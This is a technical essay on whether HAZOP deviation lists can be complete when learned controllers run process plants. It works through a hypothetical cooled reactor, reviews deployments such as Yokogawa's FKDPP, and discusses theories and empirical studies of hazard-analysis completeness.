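# Whether deviation lists for learned process controllers can be complete

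## HAZOP, deviation lists and learned controllers

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review of an industrial plant. A small team goes through the design one section at a time and lists the ways each section could deviate from its intended operation. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what safeguards are in place. Chemical, oil and gas companies use the list to decide which alarms, valves and shutdown devices a plant needs.

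The deviation list has to cover the control system as well as the pipes and pumps. For most of HAZOP's history this was manageable, because controllers ran on short formulas that an engineer could read. Since 2022, a few plants have let controllers operate valves using rules learned from data or in a simulator. Can a team still list every deviation that matters if nobody can predict everything such a controller might do?

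HAZOP comes from ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to study the design of a new phenol plant. The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the ICI safety specialist who later popularised the method, credits it to Ken Gee, a production manager. Gee applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to a plant design. People outside ICI could first take HAZOP courses in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough disaster at a British chemical works, and the first course was fully booked.

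The international standard for HAZOP is IEC 61882, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2001. The current edition is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). It is a general guide, and some industries, including the process industries, have more specific ones.

### Working through the drawing

The team starts from a drawing that shows every pipe, vessel, valve and instrument, and divides it into nodes. A node is a piece of plant, such as a single pipe between two vessels, small enough that someone can state what it is for. That statement is the node's design intent. The IEC writes "part" for node and "property" for parameter, and expects smaller parts where a system is complex or the risk is high. The team then picks the parameters that describe the intent, such as flow, temperature, pressure, level and composition, and combines each one with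 a set of guide words to form deviations, such as "less flow". The seven basic guide words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. Four others, *early*, *late*, *before* and *after*, deal with timing and order.

Seven guide words and five parameters give a grid of 35 cells for each node. Some cells stay empty because combinations like "reverse temperature" describe nothing that could happen. The study leader generally decides beforehand which combinations apply.

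The government of New South Wales, Australia, makes a HAZOP part of its approval process for hazardous plants, and the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes how the meetings run. Five to eight people attend, including design engineers and operating staff, under an experienced chair who is independent of the plant's operator. The process designer explains one pipeline and what it should do, and the chair takes the group through the guide words. For each deviation, the group looks for causes, then consequences, and then safeguards already in the design. If the safeguards look too weak for the likelihood and severity of the harm, the group records the problem, names someone to deal with it and moves on without trying to solve it during the meeting. After the last pipeline, the group goes over the whole drawing again with additional guide words.

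The Department says that applying the guide words explores "every conceivable way" operation could depart from the design intent. It also expects the team to reject causes that seem too unlikely and consequences that seem trivial, so what gets recorded depends a good deal on judgement.

### One row of a worksheet

A hypothetical reactor illustrates the method. A stirred tank with a cooling jacket runs a heat-releasing reaction at 90 °C. Feed flows in, product flows out, and coolant in the jacket removes the heat. An independent trip shuts the reaction down at 110 °C, and temperatures above 130 °C damage the tank.

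A safety instrumented system (SIS) performs the trip. It consists of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls, that bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In this reactor, the SIS has its own thermometer and uses its own valves to stop the feed and turn on full cooling. A demand is an occasion when an SIS must act to prevent harm.

For the coolant line, the design intent is a flow that holds the contents of the tank at 90 °C. Suppose for the moment that an ordinary temperature controller sets the coolant valve. A team that joined *less* to *flow* might fill in this row:

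| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flow of coolant | Coolant pump fails; strainer blocks; thermometer reads low, so the temperature controller closes the coolant valve | Tank heats up; the reaction speeds up and releases heat faster; damage above 130 °C | High-temperature alarm; independent trip at 110 °C | Give the alarm its own thermometer; add a low-flow alarm on the coolant line |

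A scenario is one path through the row, from a cause through the deviation to a consequence, together with the safeguards that could interrupt it. Teams keep the causes separate because a safeguard may work against one cause but not another. If the alarm uses the same thermometer as the controller, it protects against a failed pump, but it won't sound when a faulty reading makes the controller close the valve by mistake. In that scenario, the trip is the only safeguard left.

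### From PID loops to learned controllers

The ordinary temperature controller in that row would almost certainly be a PID loop, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems, traces the idea to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. A PID loop takes one measurement, compares it with a target (the setpoint) and moves one valve. If *e* is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, the coolant valve's opening *u* is

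$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time and the third to how fast the error is changing. With $K_P$ at 5% per degree, the first term opens the valve 10 percentage points further at a reading of 92 °C than at 90 °C. Three numbers define the whole rule, and a HAZOP team can use them to work out which way the valve will move for a given fault.

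Model predictive control (MPC) instead relies on an explicit mathematical model of the process. At each step, a computer uses the model to search for the sequence of future moves that minimizes an objective function within stated limits, applies the first move, and then searches again with fresh measurements. Plants often run MPC above the PID loops, under the name advanced process control (APC). It sends setpoints to the loops, which adjust the valves.

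A learned controller also aims at a low cost, but most of the computation takes place before it ever touches the plant. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the task as a search for a policy π, a rule that turns the state of the plant *x* into control moves *u*:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_t\in\mathbb{U}(x_t),\quad \mathbb{P}[x_t\in\mathbb{X}_t]\ge 1-\delta_t$$

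φ is the cost of each step, for instance the distance from 90 °C plus the price of the coolant. 𝕌 is the set of moves the valves allow, and 𝕏 is the set of states the engineers want the process to stay in. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, usually on a simulator, until the expected sum of costs is low. After training, the controller computes each move from the current measurements without further search.

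The last condition in the formula keeps the plant inside its limits only with a certain probability at each step. If δ is one in a thousand and each step lasts a minute, the condition still permits an average of 1.4 minutes a day outside the limits. Bloor and colleagues warn that the usual constrained version of reinforcement learning is weaker still, because it satisfies constraints only in expectation, which they say is typically insufficient for engineering systems. Standard methods do not guarantee stability either.

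Where a learned controller sends its output matters a great deal to a HAZOP team. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that sets valve openings itself, AI that enters setpoints for existing loops, and AI that only suggests setpoints to a person. A wrong valve opening acts on the plant at once, while a wrong setpoint goes through a PID loop, which steers the plant steadily toward the wrong target.

Commercial products exist at each level. In November 2026, the German chemicals group Evonik described a system at its Marl and Antwerp sites that calculates efficient operating points and shows them on a dashboard, leaving the decisions to operators. In oil refining, PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents that issue new setpoints every few minutes in closed loop, without a person entering them. The American vendor Imubit sells *Deep Learning Process Control*, a neural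 network that works alongside a plant's existing APC, within bounds that operators set as it runs. Direct control of valves is rarer.

### Learned controllers in working plants

The longest-running public case of direct control is a distillation column that separates butadiene in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that passed from JSR Corporation to ENEOS Materials after the work began. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, because neither PID nor APC had been able to do this. Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, ran both valves for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, which Yokogawa (2023) called the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The K in FKDPP stands for "kernel", a technique that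 works from similarity to sampled data, so the controller is learned but is not a neural network.

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," says Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a trade report that Yokogawa sponsored. By his account, engineers trained the controller on a simulator, and for six months operators then reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. When the controller took over the valves, rule-based limits constrained its moves. The alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active in the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant's ordinary loops. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and go back to conventional control.

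In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that operators rang a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. Nothing went wrong, and the operators came to trust it. But these operators had worked the two valves by hand, and a HAZOP team compiling a deviation list would normally ask people like them what the valves might do.

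The second deployment is larger. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal, the stage that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, training them on a simulator first, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would apply. The announcement does not detail what limits the agents' moves, so outsiders have less information than they do about Yokkaichi.

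Honeywell's system for Borouge, a plastics maker in Abu Dhabi, differs from these systems. Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" at its Ruwais site. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which detects abnormal situations and responds with recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell does not say that it sets valves. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes an AI layer that Honeywell keeps separate from the core control system, with responses that the plant's experts check before operators can use them. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), a Honeywell director says that the system carries out changes the user has approved and that users can pause it.

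However, the system can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. If a PID loop were using that sensor, the loop would then act on the calculated value, and the AI would be moving a valve without writing to it directly. In a HAZOP worksheet, the AI would belong in the causes column, along with the faulty thermometer.

### The reactor with a neural controller

A neural network now replaces the PID loop on the invented reactor. Its 200 inputs are the last 10 one-minute samples of 20 measurements from around the tank. Every minute it sets the feed, coolant and product outflow valves directly, each anywhere from 0 to 100% open, with no PID loops underneath. The trip at 110 °C is unchanged and still has its own thermometer and valves.

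A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and repeats this over several layers. Training sets the weights. A modest network for this reactor, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, would have 17,219 adjustable numbers, compared with three in the PID loop.

The row for "less flow of coolant" keeps its consequences and safeguards, but its list of causes changes. The PID loop closed the coolant valve when its thermometer read low, which is a known fault. The network might close it in response to some combination of 200 accurate readings, and nobody can identify those combinations by looking at the weights. The network also sets all three valves in the same minute, so it can open the feed while it closes the coolant. A team working through the drawing would consider "more flow" in the feed line and "less flow" in the coolant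 line in separate rows, perhaps on different days.

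## What "complete" means for a list of deviations

Suppose the team fills in every row for the reactor, including "more flow" of feed and "less flow" of coolant. Is its list complete? People who argue about this often have different lists in mind, because a HAZOP worksheet can be complete in four separate ways:

- It covers all deviations if some entry fits whatever the feed, coolant and product flows do.
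- It covers all causes if the team has written down every event that could produce each deviation. For "less flow of coolant", that now includes every set of 200 readings to which the network responds by closing the valve.
- It covers all consequences if it includes everything that could follow, such as coolant boiling in the jacket when the flow nearly stops.
- It covers all scenarios if it includes every chain from cause to harm, among them chains that need two deviations at once or several in a certain order.

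A worksheet can cover every deviation and still be incomplete in the other three respects. If nobody on the team considers that a maintenance crew might leave a hand valve on the coolant line half shut, the worksheet will still have a row for "less flow of coolant", but it will lack that cause and every scenario that starts with it.

Some statements about HAZOP look contradictory but concern different lists. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says that combining standard guide words with process parameters produces every conceivable deviation from design intent. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) concludes that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. Both can be right, because Primatech's claim is about deviations and the paper's is about hazards and scenarios.

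### Why a short list can cover every flow

A flow is a single number. Once someone has fixed the intended value, every other value lies above or below it. Teams treat zero flow and backward flow separately because their effects tend to differ from those of a mere shortfall. A valve opening cannot go below zero, so for the network's commands four entries are enough. If *u* is the opening and *u\** is the intended opening, somewhere above zero, then exactly one of these is true:

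$$u=0,\qquad 0<u<u^*,\qquad u=u^*,\qquad u>u^*$$

The valve is closed, open less than intended, open as intended, or open more than intended. A real team would allow a small tolerance around the intended opening *u\**, but this doesn't affect the argument. The four entries cover all of the infinitely many possible openings by definition, so the list includes an opening of 37.2% even if nobody thought of it.

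This holds whether a PID loop or a neural network sets the valve. Both produce an opening between 0 and 100%, so for a single valve, at least, the network's thousands of weights add no entries to the list of deviations.

*HAZOP* (Royer, 2009), which French engineers learn from, makes a similar claim, that pairing parameters with guide words should exhaustively cover the conceivable deviations. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) makes the claim more carefully. J. R. Taylor, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, had worked with the chemical company Grindsted Products on the safety of a new methanol distillation unit, from the early drawings until the plant started up. The report calls HAZOP "internally complete", at least for its starting points, meaning that it allows a complete analysis of disturbances within a model of the plant made of mass balances,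 energy balances and the properties of the substances.

The qualification matters because a model can leave things out. Taylor and colleagues list the omissions to look for: a place where material or energy collects, a substance or form of energy, a property of a substance, or a route by which something moves. Their own forms ignored the height of equipment, and therefore potential energy. One result was that methanol flowed backward from a riser through a pump and escaped. The distillation residue also formed a scum, so operators could not fill a drum in one go. "More", "less" and "reverse" cover everything that can happen to the flow in a pipe on the drawing, but they do not cover a drain valve that the drawing omits.

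Guide words are also less precise when the parameter is not a number. Composition, for example, can deviate in as many ways as there are contaminants. "As well as flow" means little until the team asks what else could happen while the liquid flows. Primatech gives chemical reaction and foaming as answers. The phrase covers these and any others, but the team still has to think of each one.

Rushton, Gowers and colleagues make much the same assessment in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They surveyed ten offshore operating companies for Britain's safety regulator, and they list the high level of completeness in the deviations as one of HAZOP's attractions. They add that some guide words are catch-alls that are hard to cover fully, that others are ambiguous for certain equipment, and that a team may still miss a cause or consequence of a deviation it has considered.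 Much depends on the skill of the leader and the team. Primatech also attributes missed scenarios partly to how creatively people can think in the meetings, and partly to limits of the method and poor quality control.

A full set of deviations gives the team some protection against missed causes, because the same scenario can turn up under several headings. A team that overlooks a jammed valve under "more flow" into a tank may catch it under "more level". Rushton and colleagues call this "two bites of the cherry", but warn that the repetition is tedious and makes people less interested in proposing causes. They also found that only a minority of the companies made an entry for every guide word. Where a company records only the problems that led to an action, an outsider cannot tell whether the team judged a deviation harmless or never discussed it.

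Nuclear engineers had a similar argument over accident scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of the risks of nuclear power, objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and any written list is finite, so every analysis must be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answered that each entry is a category containing many scenarios, and that adding a category called "other" makes the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but thought it useful because analysts must then give "other" a probability and defend the figure with evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet.

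"Other than" closes a HAZOP list in the same way, but a worksheet does not normally attach a probability to it, so the list is formally complete while the team still has no estimate of how likely the unlisted deviations are. Kaplan and Garrick's other reply applies better here. They pointed out that any alternative to building reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. The same is true when a plant compares a network with a PID loop, so an incomplete list counts against the network only to the extent that it omits more deviations, or worse ones, than the loop's list does.

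### Complete relative to a vocabulary

How would anyone know that a list of causes or scenarios was complete? Taylor took up the question in Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, where he argued that an analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. The 1982 report defines two measures. One is the proportion of potential risk sources that the analysis finds. The other is the proportion of the actual risk, measured as expected loss. If source *i* has probability $p_i$ and causes loss $x_i$, and *F* is the set of sources that the analysis found among *N* in all, then

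$$C_1=\frac{|F|}{N},\qquad C_2=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}p_i x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i x_i}$$

The share of risk sources a team finds can differ greatly from the share of expected loss those sources account for. If one of a plant's ten risk sources accounts for 90% of the expected loss, a team that finds only the other nine has found 90% of the sources but covered 10% of the expected loss.

Both formulas have the full list in the denominator, but the full list is what is in doubt, so Taylor and colleagues concede that calculating them directly begs the question to some extent. They suggest that analysts instead compare their list with accident reports from similar plants, compare it with what happens when their own plant runs, or measure other methods against one that is complete within well-defined limits. They give operator errors as an example of the last option. An operator can interact with a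 plant in a limited number of ways, so analysts can list every type of error.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, built a method around limits of this kind. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, starts from two questions, "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?", which he says HAZOP cannot answer on its own. His method, which he later called ontological hazard analysis, begins with a very simple description of the system. The analysts list every object in it, every property of those objects and every relation between them. They use this list as a vocabulary and look for every hazard they can express in it, with the HAZOP guide words as prompts. They then add a little detail to the description, which extends the vocabulary, and repeat the search. At each step they show that the more detailed description still satisfies the simpler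 one.

At the end, analysts can claim relative completeness, meaning that the list contains every hazard the vocabulary can express. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) said he found it odd to hear that completeness is impossible, since any decent method comes with a test for relative completeness, even if only an informal one. He advised analysts to state their criterion, show that they have met it, and then ask what phenomena it leaves out.

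Suppose the objects in the reactor example are the tank, the three valves, the feed, the coolant and the product, and the properties are the valve openings and the temperature of the contents. The claim then covers "the coolant valve is closed while the feed valve is open" and "the contents are above 130 °C", because both can be expressed in these terms. It does not cover a thermometer that reads low, because the list of objects has no thermometer. The analysts can add one, and each such addition makes the vocabulary richer and the list of hazards longer, but there is always something else that nobody has named.

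Ladkin's worked example, *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, has the same limit. It analyses a tank that takes in steam, hydrocarbon and a catalyst. The first description lists 18 objects, including the tank, its pipes and its valves, and the tank and pipes can be either intact or ruptured. Rivets are not on the list. A weak riveted joint might cause a real tank to burst at a pressure that a sound tank would survive, but the chapter states that the analyst can infer nothing about things outside the vocabulary.

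Two larger case studies, by Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, show the method working on a small vocabulary and on a growing one. The first covers trains on lightly used German lines that have no signals. Its initial description had only trains, blocks of track and three relations: a train is in a block, may be there under central control, or may be there under local control. With so few terms, the analysts could go through all 256 possible statements, which reduced to a couple of dozen different ones, and pick out the six that state safety requirements. The list is demonstrably complete within that vocabulary, but the vocabulary cannot describe an obstruction on the track, which the analysts added two levels later.

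The other study dealt with the network that links electronic devices in a car. Combining 14 elements with 13 guide words gave 182 combinations, of which 59 were meaningful. The analysts could express only 32% of the deviations in their initial vocabulary. As they added the missing terms, the share rose to 84% with 39 elements and 95% with 54. The guide words had evidently prompted them to use knowledge that was not yet in the description, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. But the 95% is a share of the deviations that the same analysts had already thought of, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

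A story Ladkin tells in the 2016 discussion supports both sides. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used formal analysis to find that a worked example in a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson was not a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had not identified either. The method did better than two able people on a small textbook example, but a fourth analyst might still find more.

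Paul Bennett, a British systems engineer, replied to Ladkin the same day in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (Bennett, 2016). He granted that completeness may be hard to prove mathematically and said that the engineer's duty is to make best efforts with current, accepted techniques. He had told a school student that imagination was the most important attribute for his job. He wrote that however complete a list seems, there are probably still ways the system "can throw you a new hazard".

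The two men disagree less than it seems, since Ladkin also tells analysts to look outside their own criterion. Relative completeness adds something to best efforts that other people can check. A reviewer can object that the vocabulary for the reactor doesn't include a thermometer, but has no similar way to check a team's assurance that it thought hard. Companies can do something similar without formal logic by borrowing a vocabulary. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study* proposes benchmarking a study's scenarios against a published classification, such as the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for the safety systems of offshore platforms.

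### One judgement for each entry

A list of deviations is easy to make complete if its entries are vague enough. The entry "something goes wrong" covers every hazard of every plant. To address this weakness, Taylor and colleagues paired completeness with a second measure, discrimination, the share of identified risk sources that later prove real. They point out that without it, an analyst can easily produce many entries by saying only that each may be a threat.

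A stricter requirement suits the worksheet better because its purpose is to match safeguards to harms. An entry is useful only if the same judgement about the consequence and the safeguard holds for every case it covers.

Each of the reactor's three valves can be closed, open less than intended, open as intended or open more than intended, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. All but one of these are deviations. Of the 63 deviations, nine involve a single valve, 27 involve two valves and 27 involve all three. The rows of an ordinary HAZOP correspond to the nine single-valve deviations. Primatech warns leaders that a team may miss scenarios by focusing on individual nodes, and suggests adding a "global" node for the whole process. When a controller moves all three valves in the same minute, a team has good reason to go through the other 54 deviations as well, which it could do in a day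 or two.

The list of 63 is short, and it is complete for the positions of the valves at any moment. But it fails the one-judgement test, because "less coolant" covers both a harmless 5% shortfall and a 60% shortfall that could wreck the tank.

A crude heat balance puts numbers on this. Assume that the coolant enters at 20 °C and that the heat it removes is proportional to its flow and to the gap between its temperature and the tank's. Ignore for the moment the extra heat that the reaction releases as it warms up. If the coolant flow is a fraction *f* of normal and the feed is *q* times normal, the tank settles at

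$$T = 20+70\,\frac{q}{f}\ \ \text{°C}$$

Normal operation (*q* = *f* = 1) gives 90 °C, as it should. With normal feed, a 5% shortfall in coolant gives 94 °C. A 60% shortfall gives 195 °C, far past both the trip and the damage limit. Solving for those two limits splits "less coolant" into three parts:

| Coolant shortfall, normal feed | Where the tank would settle | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 22% | Below 110 °C | Poorer product; no demand on the trip |
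| 22% to 36% | 110–130 °C | A demand on the trip, but the tank survives even if the trip fails |
| Above 36%, including a closed valve | Above 130 °C | The trip must work or the tank suffers damage |

A real reactor would reach each limit at a smaller shortfall, because warmer contents react faster, but the table would keep the same shape. Each row now passes the test, but the boundaries between rows differ from those between the guide words. "Less" splits into three parts, and "no coolant" belongs with the worst of them.

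The boundaries also move with the other valves. If the network opens the feed valve to admit 30% more feed, the tank would settle at 111 °C with normal coolant flow. A 5% coolant shortfall, harmless on its own, would raise that to 116 °C. In this simple model only the ratio *q*/*f* matters. Below 1.29 there is no demand on the trip, and above 1.57 only the trip prevents damage. Three entries written in terms of the ratio are more useful to the team than a much longer list with one entry for each valve.

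Whether a deviation is dangerous also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that a complete loss of cooling would warm the tank by 1 °C a minute. A 60% shortfall would then warm it by 0.6 °C in one minute and would take about 37 minutes to bring it to the trip temperature. An entry that says "60% less coolant" without a duration still covers both a harmless case and a dangerous one.

In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) simulated a similar reactor, a cooled tank that makes propylene glycol at 86 °C, with a safety limit of 97 °C. They changed the flow of one feed by four amounts, first with the coolant flow held constant and then with a conventional controller adjusting it. With the controller on, the reactor returned smoothly to 86 °C after increases of 30% and 66%. After an increase of 120%, and also after a decrease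 of 17%, the controller made matters worse and caused oscillations. A deviation list therefore needs at least two entries for "more feed" and one for "less feed", even though less feed sounds safe. The boundaries between smooth recovery and oscillation depend on the controller as well as the chemistry, even though this was only a PI controller, with two adjustable numbers.

Programmers at Loughborough University automated HAZOP with a program called AutoHAZID. It gave about ten causes for each consequence, where a human team's published study of the same plant gave about two. Wakeman, Chung and colleagues explain in *Computer Aided Hazard Identification* that many of the extra entries were near-duplicates. For example, the program named every isolation valve on a line separately, where the human team had written "isolation valve closed in error". The programmers merged similar faults on the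 same line but kept faults on different lines apart, because the pressure might make a leak in one place more worrying than a leak in another. Other entries were too general. The program used "fluid release" for both a leak of cooling water and a leak of flammable liquid, although the two call for different safeguards.

Splitting entries until every one passes can make the list too long. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that HAZOP leads to a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. Good boundaries keep the number of entries down, and the reactor needed only two. Finding them required at least a crude model of the process, which guide words do not supply. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with their distillation unit, where the drawings were enough to predict that a disturbance could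 happen, but its size and importance were hard to predict.

### More than what?

The discussion so far assumes that the intended opening *u\** is known. For a pipe or a pump, the designer has stated the intent. HAZOP depends on that statement because it assumes, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) puts it, that a problem can arise only through some deviation from the intended design. Even in ordinary plants, the statement tends to lack detail. Primatech says that there is no universal standard for what design intent should include, and that teams often just pick parameters from a checklist and probably miss scenarios as a result.

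For a PID loop, the formula gives the intended output at each moment, so a coolant valve that does not follow it has deviated. For a learned controller, the intended output can be calculated only from the network itself. If whatever the network outputs counts as intended, it can never deviate, however badly it behaves, and nobody has written down a different intended output.

The engineers who trained the network wrote down the cost function it had to minimize. That function only ranks results. It does not give the right opening for a particular set of 200 readings, and if someone had a table of right openings, there would have been little need for training. Model predictive control also uses a cost function, but an engineer can rerun its calculation and see why it made a given move.

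The HAZOP of the distillation unit overlooked many hazards of the type "valve opens through misoperation" or "valve stays open because someone forgot to close it". Taylor and colleagues thought this was natural, because HAZOP uses no information about operating procedures and so gives the team no basis for saying which operations the plant requires. Before programming the controller, the plant's engineers had described each step of the process on a sheet, with the position of every valve. A second analysis checked each of these steps for possible errors, but a network that learned by trial and error has no such sheets to check.

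One way to repair this is to drop the intended output and judge the network's moves by what they do to the process. A move counts as a deviation if it takes the plant outside its limits, or would do so if it continued. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a younger alternative to HAZOP, takes a similar approach. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to systems with machine-learned parts, using a checklist in which the analyst asks whether a control action would violate a constraint if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Because the analyst judges actions against constraints, nobody has to specify the best action.

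The other repair is to choose a reference controller and measure the network against it. On the reactor, the old PID loop could run alongside the network with its output disconnected from the coolant valve. "Less coolant" would then mean less than the PID loop would have given, and the guide words would work as before for that valve. The feed and product valves would need their own reference controllers.

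Defining deviations against a reference has a basic weakness. A company installs a learned controller because it expects different moves from the ones it had before, so many of the deviations will be improvements. At Yokkaichi, the nearest thing to a reference was the operators' own habits, and the unfamiliar moves that made them call their manager departed from those habits but did no harm. The reference can also be wrong. In the Bratislava simulation, the conventional controller made things worse in two of four cases, so it would have been a poor reference in those cases.

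The comparison also has a technical problem. Suppose the network holds the tank at a steady 91 °C because that saves coolant. The PID loop running alongside registers an error of one degree every minute, and its integral term adds these errors up. Since the loop's output doesn't control the valve, the error persists and the opening it recommends gradually rises to 100%. The worksheet would then show a growing shortage of coolant although nothing in the reactor has changed. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the integral term at intervals, but then the reference depends on how often they reset it.

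Limits do better on the one-judgement test. An entry such as "feed-to-coolant ratio above 1.57 for long enough to pass 130 °C" includes its consequence, and it applies equally to a PID loop, a network or a person at the valve. But limits leave out everything short of harm. A network that wastes coolant for a month, or that has begun to respond oddly to a failing sensor, breaks no limit and so produces no entry, though an operability study ought to find both problems. Comparing the network with the reference might catch either one early.

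For hazards, then, the limits should define the deviations, and the reference is more useful for prompting questions. Danko and colleagues used the two together, although they weren't trying to solve this problem. They used the 97 °C limit to determine which outcomes were unacceptable, and a run with constant coolant flow as a very simple reference to separate the harm caused by the disturbance from the harm added by the controller. A team could make the same comparison for the neural network if it had a simulator it trusted.

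To judge by limits, the team must also decide how far ahead to look. The network's command at 10:00 may be harmless if the command at 10:01 reverses it and dangerous if the next 36 repeat it, so the team cannot classify the first command without assuming something about the later ones. It can assume that each command will continue, but then it will classify many harmless brief moves as dangerous. Or it can predict the later commands by running the network on a model of the reactor, in which case the list entry is only as reliable as the model.

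## How complete conventional HAZOP lists have been

The objection that nobody can list every deviation for a learned controller is strongest if teams can do so for ordinary plants. Nobody has a full list of any plant's hazards, so researchers compare a team's work with past accidents, a second team's findings or the results of another method.

### Comparing the methods with accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from an accident databank. They then judged which contributing factors each of four methods would have identified if analysts had applied it to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP; action error analysis, which looks for mistakes in each step of a procedure; failure mode and effect analysis,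 which goes through the ways each component can fail; and the management oversight and risk tree, which examines how an organisation controls its hazards.

They estimated that the methods would have identified a little over half of the factors, a validity of 0.55. Validity was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to identify.

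The 0.55 covers the four methods together, not HAZOP alone. It also rests on judgements made after the accidents, since nobody ran new studies of the seven plants and tracked what they missed. Hindsight may make it easy to believe that a method would have foreseen an accident, which would make the figure too high. But plants have fewer accidents from causes they have already dealt with, so a sample of accidents overrepresents causes that are hard to foresee. That would make the figure too low.

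An earlier Finnish study, Suokas's 1985 dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, did test HAZOP by having analysts study the same object in parallel without seeing each other's work. Suokas also compared their results with those of other methods and with accident records. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had some obvious gaps, which Suokas attributed largely to the search procedure being closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm. The guide words give a team the next deviation to consider, but no method for finding its causes and no rule for when to stop looking.

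American evidence comes mostly from accident investigations. US rules require a process hazard analysis for plants that handle certain highly hazardous chemicals, and HAZOP is the usual way to do one. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, where he worked. He concluded that companies had missed or underestimated hazards because the techniques were still being misapplied. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, summarises the data as 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. Failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard analysis contributed to more of these incidents than any other factor.

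The share looks much smaller across accidents of all sizes. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality* reports that the Minerals Management Service, then the American offshore regulator, examined 1,443 incidents and found that hazard identification was a contributing factor in 13%. The Chemical Safety Board investigates only selected incidents, mostly serious ones, so missed hazards may matter more in the worst accidents than in accidents generally. The two agencies may also have classified causes differently.

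### Comparing one list with another

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says it ran experiments at several sites in which two equally expert teams studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what both teams missed, by the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. If each team finds a proportion *c* of the major scenarios, and the two work independently, then a proportion *c* of one team's list will also appear on the other's. Here *c* is 0.95, and the proportion that neither team finds is

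$$(1-c)^2 = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

or one scenario in 400. That is almost certainly too optimistic. Both teams had the same guide words and, presumably, the same drawings. If one team overlooked a hazard because the drawing omitted a drain valve, the other probably did too, and the comparison can't reveal hazards of that sort. The consultancy also gives no counts behind its percentages.

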